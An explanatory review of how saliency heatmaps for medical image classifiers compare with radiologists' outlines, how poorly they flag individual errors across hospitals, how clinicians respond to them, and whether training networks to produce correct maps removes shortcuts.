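Researchers have mostly judged maps by how well they match an expert's outline of the disease. In 2022, the CheXlocalize benchmark compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The benchmark measures overlap, the shared area divided by the combined area. It also measures the hit rate, how often the hottest point of the map, or the single point that a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline.

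Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best among the saliency methods, but it did worse than the second group of radiologists. Across the ten findings, its overlap was 24.0% lower than theirs on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had significantly better overlap than the radiologists for atelectasis (airless lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly better for any finding.

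Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, as one would expect from its coarse grid. When an X-ray showed several separate patches of disease, the map often merged them into one large area. The number of patches had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's scores, but it was related to the gap in hit rate between Grad-CAM and the radiologists.

A classifier can be accurate even when its heatmaps highlight the wrong area. The DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.969 for support devices, such as chest drains and pacemakers, but the hottest point on its heatmap fell on the device in only 35.5% of the X-rays that contained one. A doctor who rejected every prediction with a misplaced hot spot would have rejected many correct ones.

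*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch. In one patient with breast cancer, the saliency map overlapped the lesion, but the model gave a cancer probability of only 0.087. Most human readers (62.9%) got the case right. Scaling the map to its own highest value may have hidden how weak the evidence was.

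The two properties are somewhat related. For four of the ten findings in CheXlocalize, the hottest point was more likely to fall inside the outline when the classifier was more confident. But all of these X-rays contained the finding, so the result doesn't cover false positives, which have no outline for the map to match.

Good maps on one set of images also do not guarantee accuracy on another. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16 to recognise findings in endoscopy images. On 500 new images of polyps, both networks' Grad-CAM maps focused on the polyp 3.6 times as much as expected by chance. On images from an outside dataset, the accuracy of every model in the study fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, to between 78% and 80%.

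### A classifier at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can be used to identify individual errors when a classifier is used at a new hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both models on 25,554 test X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and a third site made up of two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray.

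A model flagged a finding when its score was above a threshold the researchers chose using NIH data. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong, so a good error check could have caught many mistakes.

Some thresholds worked badly at the new sites. At Stanford, DenseNet still ranked X-rays with and without oedema (fluid in the lungs) fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it flagged only 0.8% of the oedema cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. Someone who looked only at the flagged findings and their heatmaps would not have noticed the missed cases.

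The researchers first compared the maps with the CheXlocalize outlines for 520 findings at Stanford. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for points radiologists chose. Results varied widely by finding. DenseNet's hottest point fell on 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but only 5.3% of areas of pleural thickening (a thickened lung lining) in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is an easy target because it is big and always in about the same place. The transformer's hottest point never fell on a pneumothorax at the NIH.

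### Anatomical enrichment

Hospitals don't have expert outlines for new patients, so an automatic check has to work without them. Chapagai and colleagues used a measure they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

Software outlines a chest region around the lungs and heart. Enrichment is the share of the heat inside that region divided by the share of the image the region covers. If 80% of the heat falls in a region that covers half the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the area lets us compare heatmaps from hospitals that crop their X-rays differently.

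At every site, DenseNet's correct and wrong flags both had a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67. The researchers used AUROC again to measure how well enrichment separated the two groups. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random correct flag has a higher value than a random wrong one. They did the same for the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold.

They also built an error detector that combined this distance with a second sign of confidence, the agreement between the model's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without. The table gives the results for DenseNet's flags:

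| AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment to the detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

At the NIH and Stanford, enrichment was no better than guessing. In Hanoi it carried some information, but adding it to the detector made the detector worse. For the transformer, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 at every site. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, it could have improved the AUROC by at most 0.011 for either model at any site.

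Confidence was a modest guide to whether a flag was right, but a more useful one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. This fell to 42.1% among the half with the highest confidence and to 50.3% among the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, the half with the highest enrichment was wrong slightly more often than the full set of flags.

### Why wrong flags have sensible maps

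When a false positive has a high score, the image features that raised the score are usually in the chest, as they are for a correct prediction. DenseNet's class activation map is an exact breakdown of its score by location, so it contains the same mistake as the score and can't reveal it. The transformer's map has no such exact link to its score, but enrichment was of little use there either.

Enrichment also wouldn't detect a classifier that relies on a chest drain, because much of the drain lies inside the chest. It could detect one that uses a hospital tag in the corner of the image, if the map shows the tag.

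For DenseNet, the relation between enrichment and correctness also reversed between hospitals. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more likely to be correct, but the detector still penalised them.

Two other saliency methods, SHAP and LIME, showed the same change, so it can't be an artifact of Grad-CAM alone. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the effect on the output. The transformer showed no clear reversal.

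A different mix of findings can produce such a reversal even if enrichment never helps with any single finding. In this hypothetical example, every map for the same finding has the same enrichment:

| | Enrichment | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flags for an enlarged heart | 1.8 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 flags for pleural thickening | 1.4 | 20 | 80 |

If we pool the flags and count ties as half, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.80 at hospital A and 0.20 at hospital B, so high enrichment appears to indicate correct flags at A but wrong ones at B. But when we consider enlarged heart or pleural thickening separately, enrichment doesn't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones at either hospital.

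Chapagai and colleagues think something like this explains much of their result. When they analysed each finding separately, DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the difference between the sites disappeared. Label quality may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the X-rays from the other two sites. Some apparent false positives in the NIH data were probably real findings that the labels missed.

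Enrichment was more informative about findings that the models had not flagged. When DenseNet missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. The researchers interpret these cases as near misses, in which the evidence was strong but the score stayed below the threshold. The model's confidence already provided most of this information. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from each new site, enrichment improved detection of missed findings by up to 0.052, but it still did not significantly improve detection of wrong flags.

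Heatmaps may still contain some information about errors. Enrichment is a crude summary that counts heat on the wrong lung as much as heat on the correct one. A radiologist could notice the difference, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with readers. Some of their samples were also small, with only 16 cases of pneumothorax at Stanford. But their result is strong evidence against trusting a finding just because the heat lies in the chest.

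### How doctors respond to heatmaps

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 covered heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input. The median study had only 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias.

Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. This figure covers all types of explanation, and it can be misleading because some studies compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), for instance, readers received the score and the Grad-CAM map together, so the study can't separate the effect of one from the other.

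Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the effect of the map from that of the prediction. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The additional gain of 0.8 percentage points from the map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the map, 31% were incorrect.

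Other studies in the review also found little benefit from heatmaps. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 X-rays during routine work, they did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer experiment, 28 clinicians were less accurate with detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, than with the simplest AI display. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed those heatmaps by hand, so the experiment tested people's reactions to heatmaps rather than a particular saliency method.

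Heatmaps seem to affect clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. Clinicians often call them understandable and say they increase trust, but more trust helps only when the prediction is right. Six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from following bad advice, and only two found a benefit. Both used a display designed to make doctors weigh alternatives, such as one showing arguments for and against a diagnosis.

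### A biased model with a suspicious map

In the experiments with wrong but plausible advice, readers may have been unable to recognise the error from the map. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study in which the maps did show signs of a problem. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave descriptions and X-rays of patients with respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

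For some patients, the advice came from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the participants saw a heatmap with the advice. The age-biased model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which are not evidence of pneumonia.

The participants' accuracy without any AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

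| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model had lowered participants' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But the heatmaps clearly didn't restore participants' normal accuracy, even though they highlighted an area that should have raised doubts.

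This may be partly because nearly 67% of the participants, according to Healthcare Dive, did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't expect a model to use a patient's age may see heat on a rib and assume that the map is imprecise. That assumption would often be reasonable, because Grad-CAM's hottest point rarely lands on some findings. Inaccurate maps of good classifiers therefore make it harder for clinicians to notice when a map correctly shows a classifier's flaw.

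### When markings help

Heatmaps sometimes help radiologists. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. Some of the gain could have come from having already seen the images.

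The maps in that study also localized tumours unusually well, with the hottest point falling inside the lesion 91% of the time. This may explain why they helped, because they could direct radiologists to small tumours they might otherwise overlook. A map can do this even if the classifier relied on something else to reach its answer.

Markings can also make advice more persuasive. In another experiment, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that was not statistically significant.

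Physicians who saw boxes also tended to accept the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing tool, and software may produce less convincing ones.

Some doctors would rather see how certain a model is than a saliency map. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which an AI tool had outlined the anatomy. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information. A map of the model's certainty got the highest average rating, 4.18, and saliency maps got the lowest, 3.62.

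When the surgeons ranked the five displays, saliency maps came fourth, ahead only of similar images from the training data. The surgeons did not rank them significantly higher than the outlines alone. One surgeon said that a saliency map shows where the model is looking but not whether it is confident. All the displays were mock-ups on a single still image, so the study measured preferences and not whether the surgeons made better decisions. Their ranking agrees with the X-ray results of Chapagai and colleagues, in which confidence was a better guide to errors than where the heat appeared on the image.

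### Reassurance about one patient

Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that post-hoc explanations can give false reassurance about individual patients, and reach a similar conclusion from their own data. When a heatmap highlights part of a lung, a doctor still has to judge whether that part is diseased, just as they would without the map. The highlighting may also make the classifier's answer seem better supported than it is.

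Rejecting flags whose heatmaps are obviously wrong, such as those with heat on the empty background, would have removed few of DenseNet's errors in the cross-hospital study. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, while 47% to 64% of its flags were wrong, depending on the site. Even if every flag with such low enrichment were wrong, rejecting them all would remove fewer than 3 of the 47 or more errors in every 100 flags. A careful radiologist might catch others, but the study by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason not to count on it.

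The argument applies much less to developers who use maps to audit a classifier. They can look for patterns across thousands of maps and test any suspected shortcut by editing the images. Some maps can be wrong without ruining the audit, because developers use them to choose what to test. A doctor with one patient usually has neither the time nor the tools for such a test.

Maps might also help a hospital notice that a classifier has started to behave differently. Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest in images from Stanford than in images from the NIH for five of the six findings they could compare. The same was true of images from Hanoi for four of ten findings. The median across all findings hardly changed, so a hospital would have to monitor each finding separately.

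Such a change doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. In Hanoi, DenseNet's average AUROC for ten findings was 0.893, compared with 0.829 for the same findings at the NIH, although cleaner labels probably account for part of the increase. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor the model's confidence instead, and use labelled X-rays from their own patients to readjust its thresholds.

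## Does training a model to produce the right heatmap change what it uses?

If a saliency map highlights a chest drain, a developer could retrain the classifier with a penalty for highlighting it. In this method, called map supervision, software computes the classifier's saliency map for each training image and adds a loss that grows when the map highlights the wrong place. Correcting the map may not correct the classifier, because a Grad-CAM map doesn't show everything the classifier relies on. It omits negative evidence, and its cells can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so the network might lower the loss and still use the drain.

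### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set out the basic method. Annotators mark the pixels that should not matter, and training minimises

loss = −Σₙ log pₙ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂sₙ/∂xₙᵢ)²

The first sum is the ordinary task loss, where pₙ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image n. In the second sum, xₙᵢ is pixel i of image n, and Aₙᵢ is 1 if an annotator marked that pixel and 0 otherwise. The quantity sₙ is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full loss also contains a standard penalty on large weights.

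For a yes-or-no classifier with class score z and probability p, sₙ is log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient works out as

∂s/∂x = (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be. The penalty is close to full strength when the prediction is confident and vanishes when the predicted probability is 0.5, however strongly the score depends on the marked pixels.

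They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With a penalty on gradients in the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reached on digits without squares.

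Annotators don't have to mark every image. In another experiment, tiny coloured pictures contained two equally good cues, one of them in the corners, and ordinary training always led the network to use the corners. Penalising the network for using them made it use the other cue instead. Marking 50 pictures, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough, as long as every training batch included some of them.

Steering a model's heatmap during training requires someone to know where the shortcut is, or to outline the disease and treat everything else as irrelevant. For unknown shortcuts, Ross and colleagues propose training one network, marking the pixels where its gradients are largest, and training another with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels. An expert then chooses between the two networks. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy.

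The weight λ is also hard to choose. Validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy on them may be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size.

### Boxes, anatomy and flipped images

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, penalised Grad-CAM maps instead of pixel gradients. They used boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on chest X-rays. For each X-ray with the disease, their penalty uses only the hottest half of the map:

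penalty = 1 − share of the hottest half that lies inside the boxes

If the map has 100 cells and 30 of the 50 hottest lie inside a box, the penalty is 0.4. Cold areas inside a box add nothing to the penalty, because the boxes are coarse and often include healthy tissue.

Drawing boxes takes a radiologist's time. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, avoid this with a method called Locus, which gets anatomical masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines whatever a text prompt such as "lungs" names. They split each image into patches, prompt the model on each patch and merge the outlines. Their penalty is

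penalty = max(0, average heat outside the mask − average heat inside it)

An average heat of 0.4 inside the mask and 0.3 outside incurs no penalty, while 0.2 inside and 0.5 outside incurs a penalty of 0.3. This tolerates rough masks and some use of the surroundings. But a chest drain mostly lies within the outline of the lungs and chest, so a pneumothorax classifier could put all its heat on the drain and incur no penalty.

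A third approach uses no masks. It compares the map of a flipped or cropped image with the map of the original, flipped or cropped in the same way. With g for the map, T for the change to the image and sim for the similarity between two maps, the loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tᵢ(xᵢ)))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tⱼ(xⱼ)))/τ)]

The sum runs over all the images in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. The loss is low when the two maps of the same image are more similar to each other than to the maps of other images. It doesn't use any information about the disease, so it can also be low when the maps always highlight the drain.

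Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, use a second network, the masker, to produce the masks. They train it to find a small, smooth region from which the classifier can identify the image confidently, but without which the classifier is unsure. They then train the classifier to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and alternate between the two steps. The method needs no annotators, but the masks depend on what the classifier already uses. If it has learned to use the drain, the drain is the region that best preserves its confidence, and the masker would probably select it.

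| Method | Penalty | What annotators supply, besides labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Gradients at marked pixels | Marks on some images |
| Faruqui and Dubey | Hottest half of the map outside the boxes | A box around each finding |
| Hossain and colleagues | More heat outside the anatomy than inside | The name of the anatomy |
| Consistency training | Maps that don't follow flips and crops | Nothing |
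| Hong and colleagues | Mismatch with a learned mask | Nothing |

Masks that take less effort to make may be worse. Hong and colleagues show a photograph of dogs for which a general segmentation model outlined mostly the surroundings. They also prove that the best possible classifier restricted to part of an object can't have a lower expected error than the best one that uses the whole object, so a mask that is too small can reduce accuracy. When they blurred everything outside the mask, all five trained classifiers they tested were more accurate with the learned masks than with the segmentation model's masks. This shows that the learned masks preserve more of the information needed for classification, but it is weaker evidence about how bad masks affect training, since the classifiers were already trained.

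### Gains in 2025 and 2026

Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 DenseNet-121 models to detect seven findings, varying the form of the penalty and its weight, which ranged from 0.25 to 1. As the weight increased, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so the stronger penalties evidently harmed a minority of the models. In the example they plot, for fluid around the lungs, the penalty lowered peak validation accuracy by about 1%.

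With a heavier penalty, the maps improved on one measure and got worse on two. More of their total heat fell inside the boxes, but they touched fewer of the boxes, and a smaller share of their hottest half lay inside one. The last result is strange because the penalty is supposed to raise that share. This may be because the formula first turns the map into zeros and ones, so a tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty then provides no gradient for training unless the software uses a smoother version of the formula.

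All three measures compare the map with the radiologists' boxes, so they measure localization, although Faruqui and Dubey describe the more concentrated maps as spatially faithful.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (October 2026) keeps Grad-CAM out of the loss altogether. The researchers add a gate, a small layer that gives each cell of the final feature maps a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the values up inside the annotated box and down outside it, and the network multiplies its feature maps by the gate before classifying. The researchers compute Grad-CAM separately, from the feature maps before the gate. They compared this with an ordinary classifier and with direct supervision of the map, on two sets of chest X-rays:

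| | AUROC | Share of heat in boxes | Box match |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, ordinary | 0.851 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| VinDr-CXR, gate | 0.862 | 0.263 | 0.209 |
| VinDr-CXR, direct supervision | 0.885 | 0.402 | 0.361 |
| RSNA pneumonia, ordinary | 0.985 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| RSNA pneumonia, gate | 0.988 | 0.379 | 0.427 |
| RSNA pneumonia, direct supervision | 0.986 | 0.568 | 0.420 |

Box match measures how well a box drawn around the heat overlaps the radiologist's box. Both kinds of supervision changed the maps a great deal, but the differences in AUROC are too small to be sure of with three training runs. The test X-rays also came from the same collections as the training X-rays, so a classifier could have kept its AUROC by continuing to use a shortcut.

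On photographs of 200 bird species, the gate raised the box match from 0.584 to 0.715 with almost no change in accuracy (74.9% and 74.8%). Direct supervision raised it to 0.769, but accuracy fell to 73.7%. Most of the gate's effect came from changes in the earlier layers, because the box match was still 0.683 when the researchers trained the gate the same way but classified from the ungated feature maps. With an earlier version of the loss, boxes on 400 training images gave more than half the improvement of boxes on all 4,794.

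The researchers also tested the bird classifiers without heatmaps, by adding noise and blur to only part of each photograph. With the background corrupted, the gated network was 72.0% accurate and the ordinary one 71.1%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With the bird corrupted, the gated network was 2.1% accurate and the ordinary one 4.8%. The gated network may have depended somewhat more on the bird, but its reliance changed much less than its maps did.

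### The brain MRI study

Akter and colleagues tested consistency training on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three kinds of brain tumour. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without the consistency loss on the same data splits. They repeated this five times with different test patients, and no patient had slices in both the training and test sets. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the researchers used the outlines only to score the maps.

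| | Ordinary training | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hottest point in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal, IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved for all three kinds of tumour. In the perturbation tests, which remove or restore parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, insertion scores improved, deletion scores got worse and region removal scores stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 were also smaller than the standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 across the five test sets. Akter and colleagues conclude that the better localization doesn't show that the maps became more faithful.

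The scores for individual tumour types suggest that the perturbation tests partly measured something other than the heatmaps. For meningioma, the ordinary network's insertion and deletion areas were both very high, at 0.96 and 0.69. For pituitary tumours, both were low, at 0.43 and 0.07. A network that tended to classify a mostly blank image as meningioma would produce this pattern whatever the order of removal. Scores for random order would help to check this, but the study doesn't report them. Even with those scores, the two columns describe different networks, so a change in deletion area could come from how a network reacts to missing pixels rather than from its map.

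The dataset also has a known bias. Akter and colleagues cite Wallis and Buvat (2022), who found that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in these images from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and the way the dataset's makers chose representative slices. For example, the pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, so a slice through a pituitary tumour shows different surroundings from a slice higher up.

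The ordinary network identified 94.9% of the pituitary tumours, but the hottest point of its heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of those slices. With the consistency loss, the figures were 94.3% and 12.7%. The network may have been using the tumour's surroundings. If so, a faithful map should stay mostly outside the tumour, and moving the heat inwards would make the map less faithful unless what the network uses changed too. The Grad-CAM grid may also have been too coarse to locate small tumours. Testing the network with the tumour blanked out, and separately with everything else blanked out, would help distinguish these explanations.

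All the networks started from a single random seed, so the five test sets show how much the results vary between patients but not between training runs. The study also shows only a few examples of maps before and after flipping, so it doesn't establish that the consistency loss made the maps more consistent. The random crops could be as small as 8% of the image, so some may have cut out the tumour entirely.

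### Changing the map and keeping the shortcut

The penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* uses gradients, which measure the effect of small pixel changes, so a network can avoid the penalty while still relying on a drain. Suppose *d* measures how visible the drain is, and equals 0 in X-rays without one and 2 in X-rays with one. A network could add nothing to the score when *d* is below 0.5, add 3 when it is above 1.5, and increase the amount steadily in between. The gradient is zero at both 0 and 2, so the penalty is zero on every training image. But erasing the drain still lowers the score by 3, for example from 2 to −1, which reduces the probability from 88% to 27%.

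Grad-CAM has other loopholes. Each cell of the last grid can draw on a large part of the image, so a network can detect the drain in one place and add the evidence to the score in a cell over the lung. It can also turn evidence for the disease into missing evidence against it. Take a network that averages a grid of four cells and adds a bias:

| | Cell outside the mask | Bias | Score | Heat outside the mask |
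|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, drain present | 8 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Before, no drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| After, drain present | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| After, no drain | −8 | 2 | 0 | No |

The scores are identical before and after, so the network still relies on the drain just as much. But the penalty falls to zero, because the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes the −8 from the map and the map never includes the bias.

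Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that real networks can change in this way. They took networks trained on ImageNet photographs and trained them further with the ordinary task loss plus a loss on the map. The form of the loss is the same as in map supervision, but the target was deliberately wrong. In one experiment, the target was a frame around the edge of the image:

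| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps that met the researchers' criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The networks could conceivably have learned to classify photographs from their edges. Heo and colleagues checked a related case, a DenseNet-121 they had trained to produce little heat where its original map was hottest. When they removed parts of 10,000 photographs, starting with those the original map marked as hottest, the outputs of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. Removing parts in the order given by the new map had less effect than removing them at random. The altered network apparently still used the same regions, although its map now highlighted others.

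A second saliency method sometimes exposes the change. For this DenseNet, layer-wise relevance propagation met the researchers' criterion for a misleading map in only 1.9% of images, compared with 98.3% for Grad-CAM. But when they moved DenseNet's Grad-CAM heat to the frame, maps made from plain gradients also moved there in 92.1% of images. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can pass that test and still produce misleading maps.

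Heo and colleagues set out to mislead, whereas developers who use map supervision want the network to improve. But the loss falls whether the network gives up the shortcut or rearranges its computation to produce the right map while still using the shortcut, so training may lead to either result.

The heatmap can even change by accident. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, adding the gate to a transformer called Swin-T raised the box match for birds from 0.280 to 0.896, by far the largest gain in the study. When the researchers recomputed the heatmaps with the gate's values treated as constants, which doesn't affect the predictions, the score dropped to 0.256, below the ordinary network's. The gradients had originally passed through the gate on their way to the feature maps, which added the gate's shape to the heatmap. In the same check on the two sets of chest X-rays,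 DenseNet-121 kept 94% and 78% of its improvement.

### Better maps and better generalization

If training a network to produce the right map changed what it relies on, the networks with the best maps should also perform best when a shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially expected this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They built two X-ray tasks with planted correlations. In the first, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from a Spanish collection and 10% from the US National Institutes of Health, and these proportions were reversed in the test images. In the second, the view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front) predicted pneumonia in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test.

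They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with five alternatives. Ross and colleagues' method and a variant called GradMask, which uses the difference between the two class scores, penalise gradients outside a mask. A third method trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Activation matching and adversarial training push the network to represent an image the same way whether or not those pixels are shuffled. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image for the heart task, and the radiologists' boxes for pneumonia.

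The table gives the average AUROC on the test images over ten training runs, and the overlap between the mask and the Integrated Gradients map:

| | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
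| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, activation matching raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the map's overlap with the disease fell. Integrated Gradients gives little weight to dark areas such as the lungs, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the overlap also fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when the researchers measured importance by covering parts of the image. On the heart task, shuffling gave the highest AUROC, although its average map had more heat on the shoulders than the one from ordinary training. Across all the training runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between overlap and AUROC on either X-ray task.

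They did find a strong relation on artificial images, where the task was to tell one cross from two. A small marker in a corner indicated the answer, so the shortcut was in a separate place from the crosses. Differences between hospitals or views can affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask, and penalizing heat outside the mask cannot remove those differences.

The penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* worked on Decoy MNIST, but on these X-rays it did not help the pneumonia classifier and made the heart classifier worse. The methods that did help can do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. When hospital and disease were unrelated, activation matching lowered the AUROC for an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63, while GradMask left it almost unchanged at 0.94.

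The datasets were small, with extreme correlations, and some methods' results varied widely between training runs. The researchers also tuned the penalties on validation images with the reversed pattern. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut wouldn't have such images, so the improvements may be smaller in practice.

### Testing without the shortcut

Map supervision can change what a network relies on. The evidence comes from accuracy on images where the shortcut is missing or misleading, not from the map. In Decoy MNIST's test images, the grey squares have random shades, which mislead a network that relies on them. Accuracy on these images rose from 55% to about 96%, so the network's reliance on the squares must have fallen. The same reasoning applies to activation matching on pneumonia, even though its maps looked worse. GradMask's rise from 0.20 to 0.49 on that task suggests that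 the network relied less on the view, although it did not learn to recognise pneumonia instead.

Any claim that map supervision has fixed a classifier should be checked with this test. Accuracy on ordinary test images can't replace it, and may even fall when the supervision works. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, a classifier that detected only the drain got 90 right but failed on all 10 where drain and disease disagreed. If retraining made it ignore the drain and get 80% right in every group, its overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, while its accuracy on those 10 would rise from 0% to 80%.

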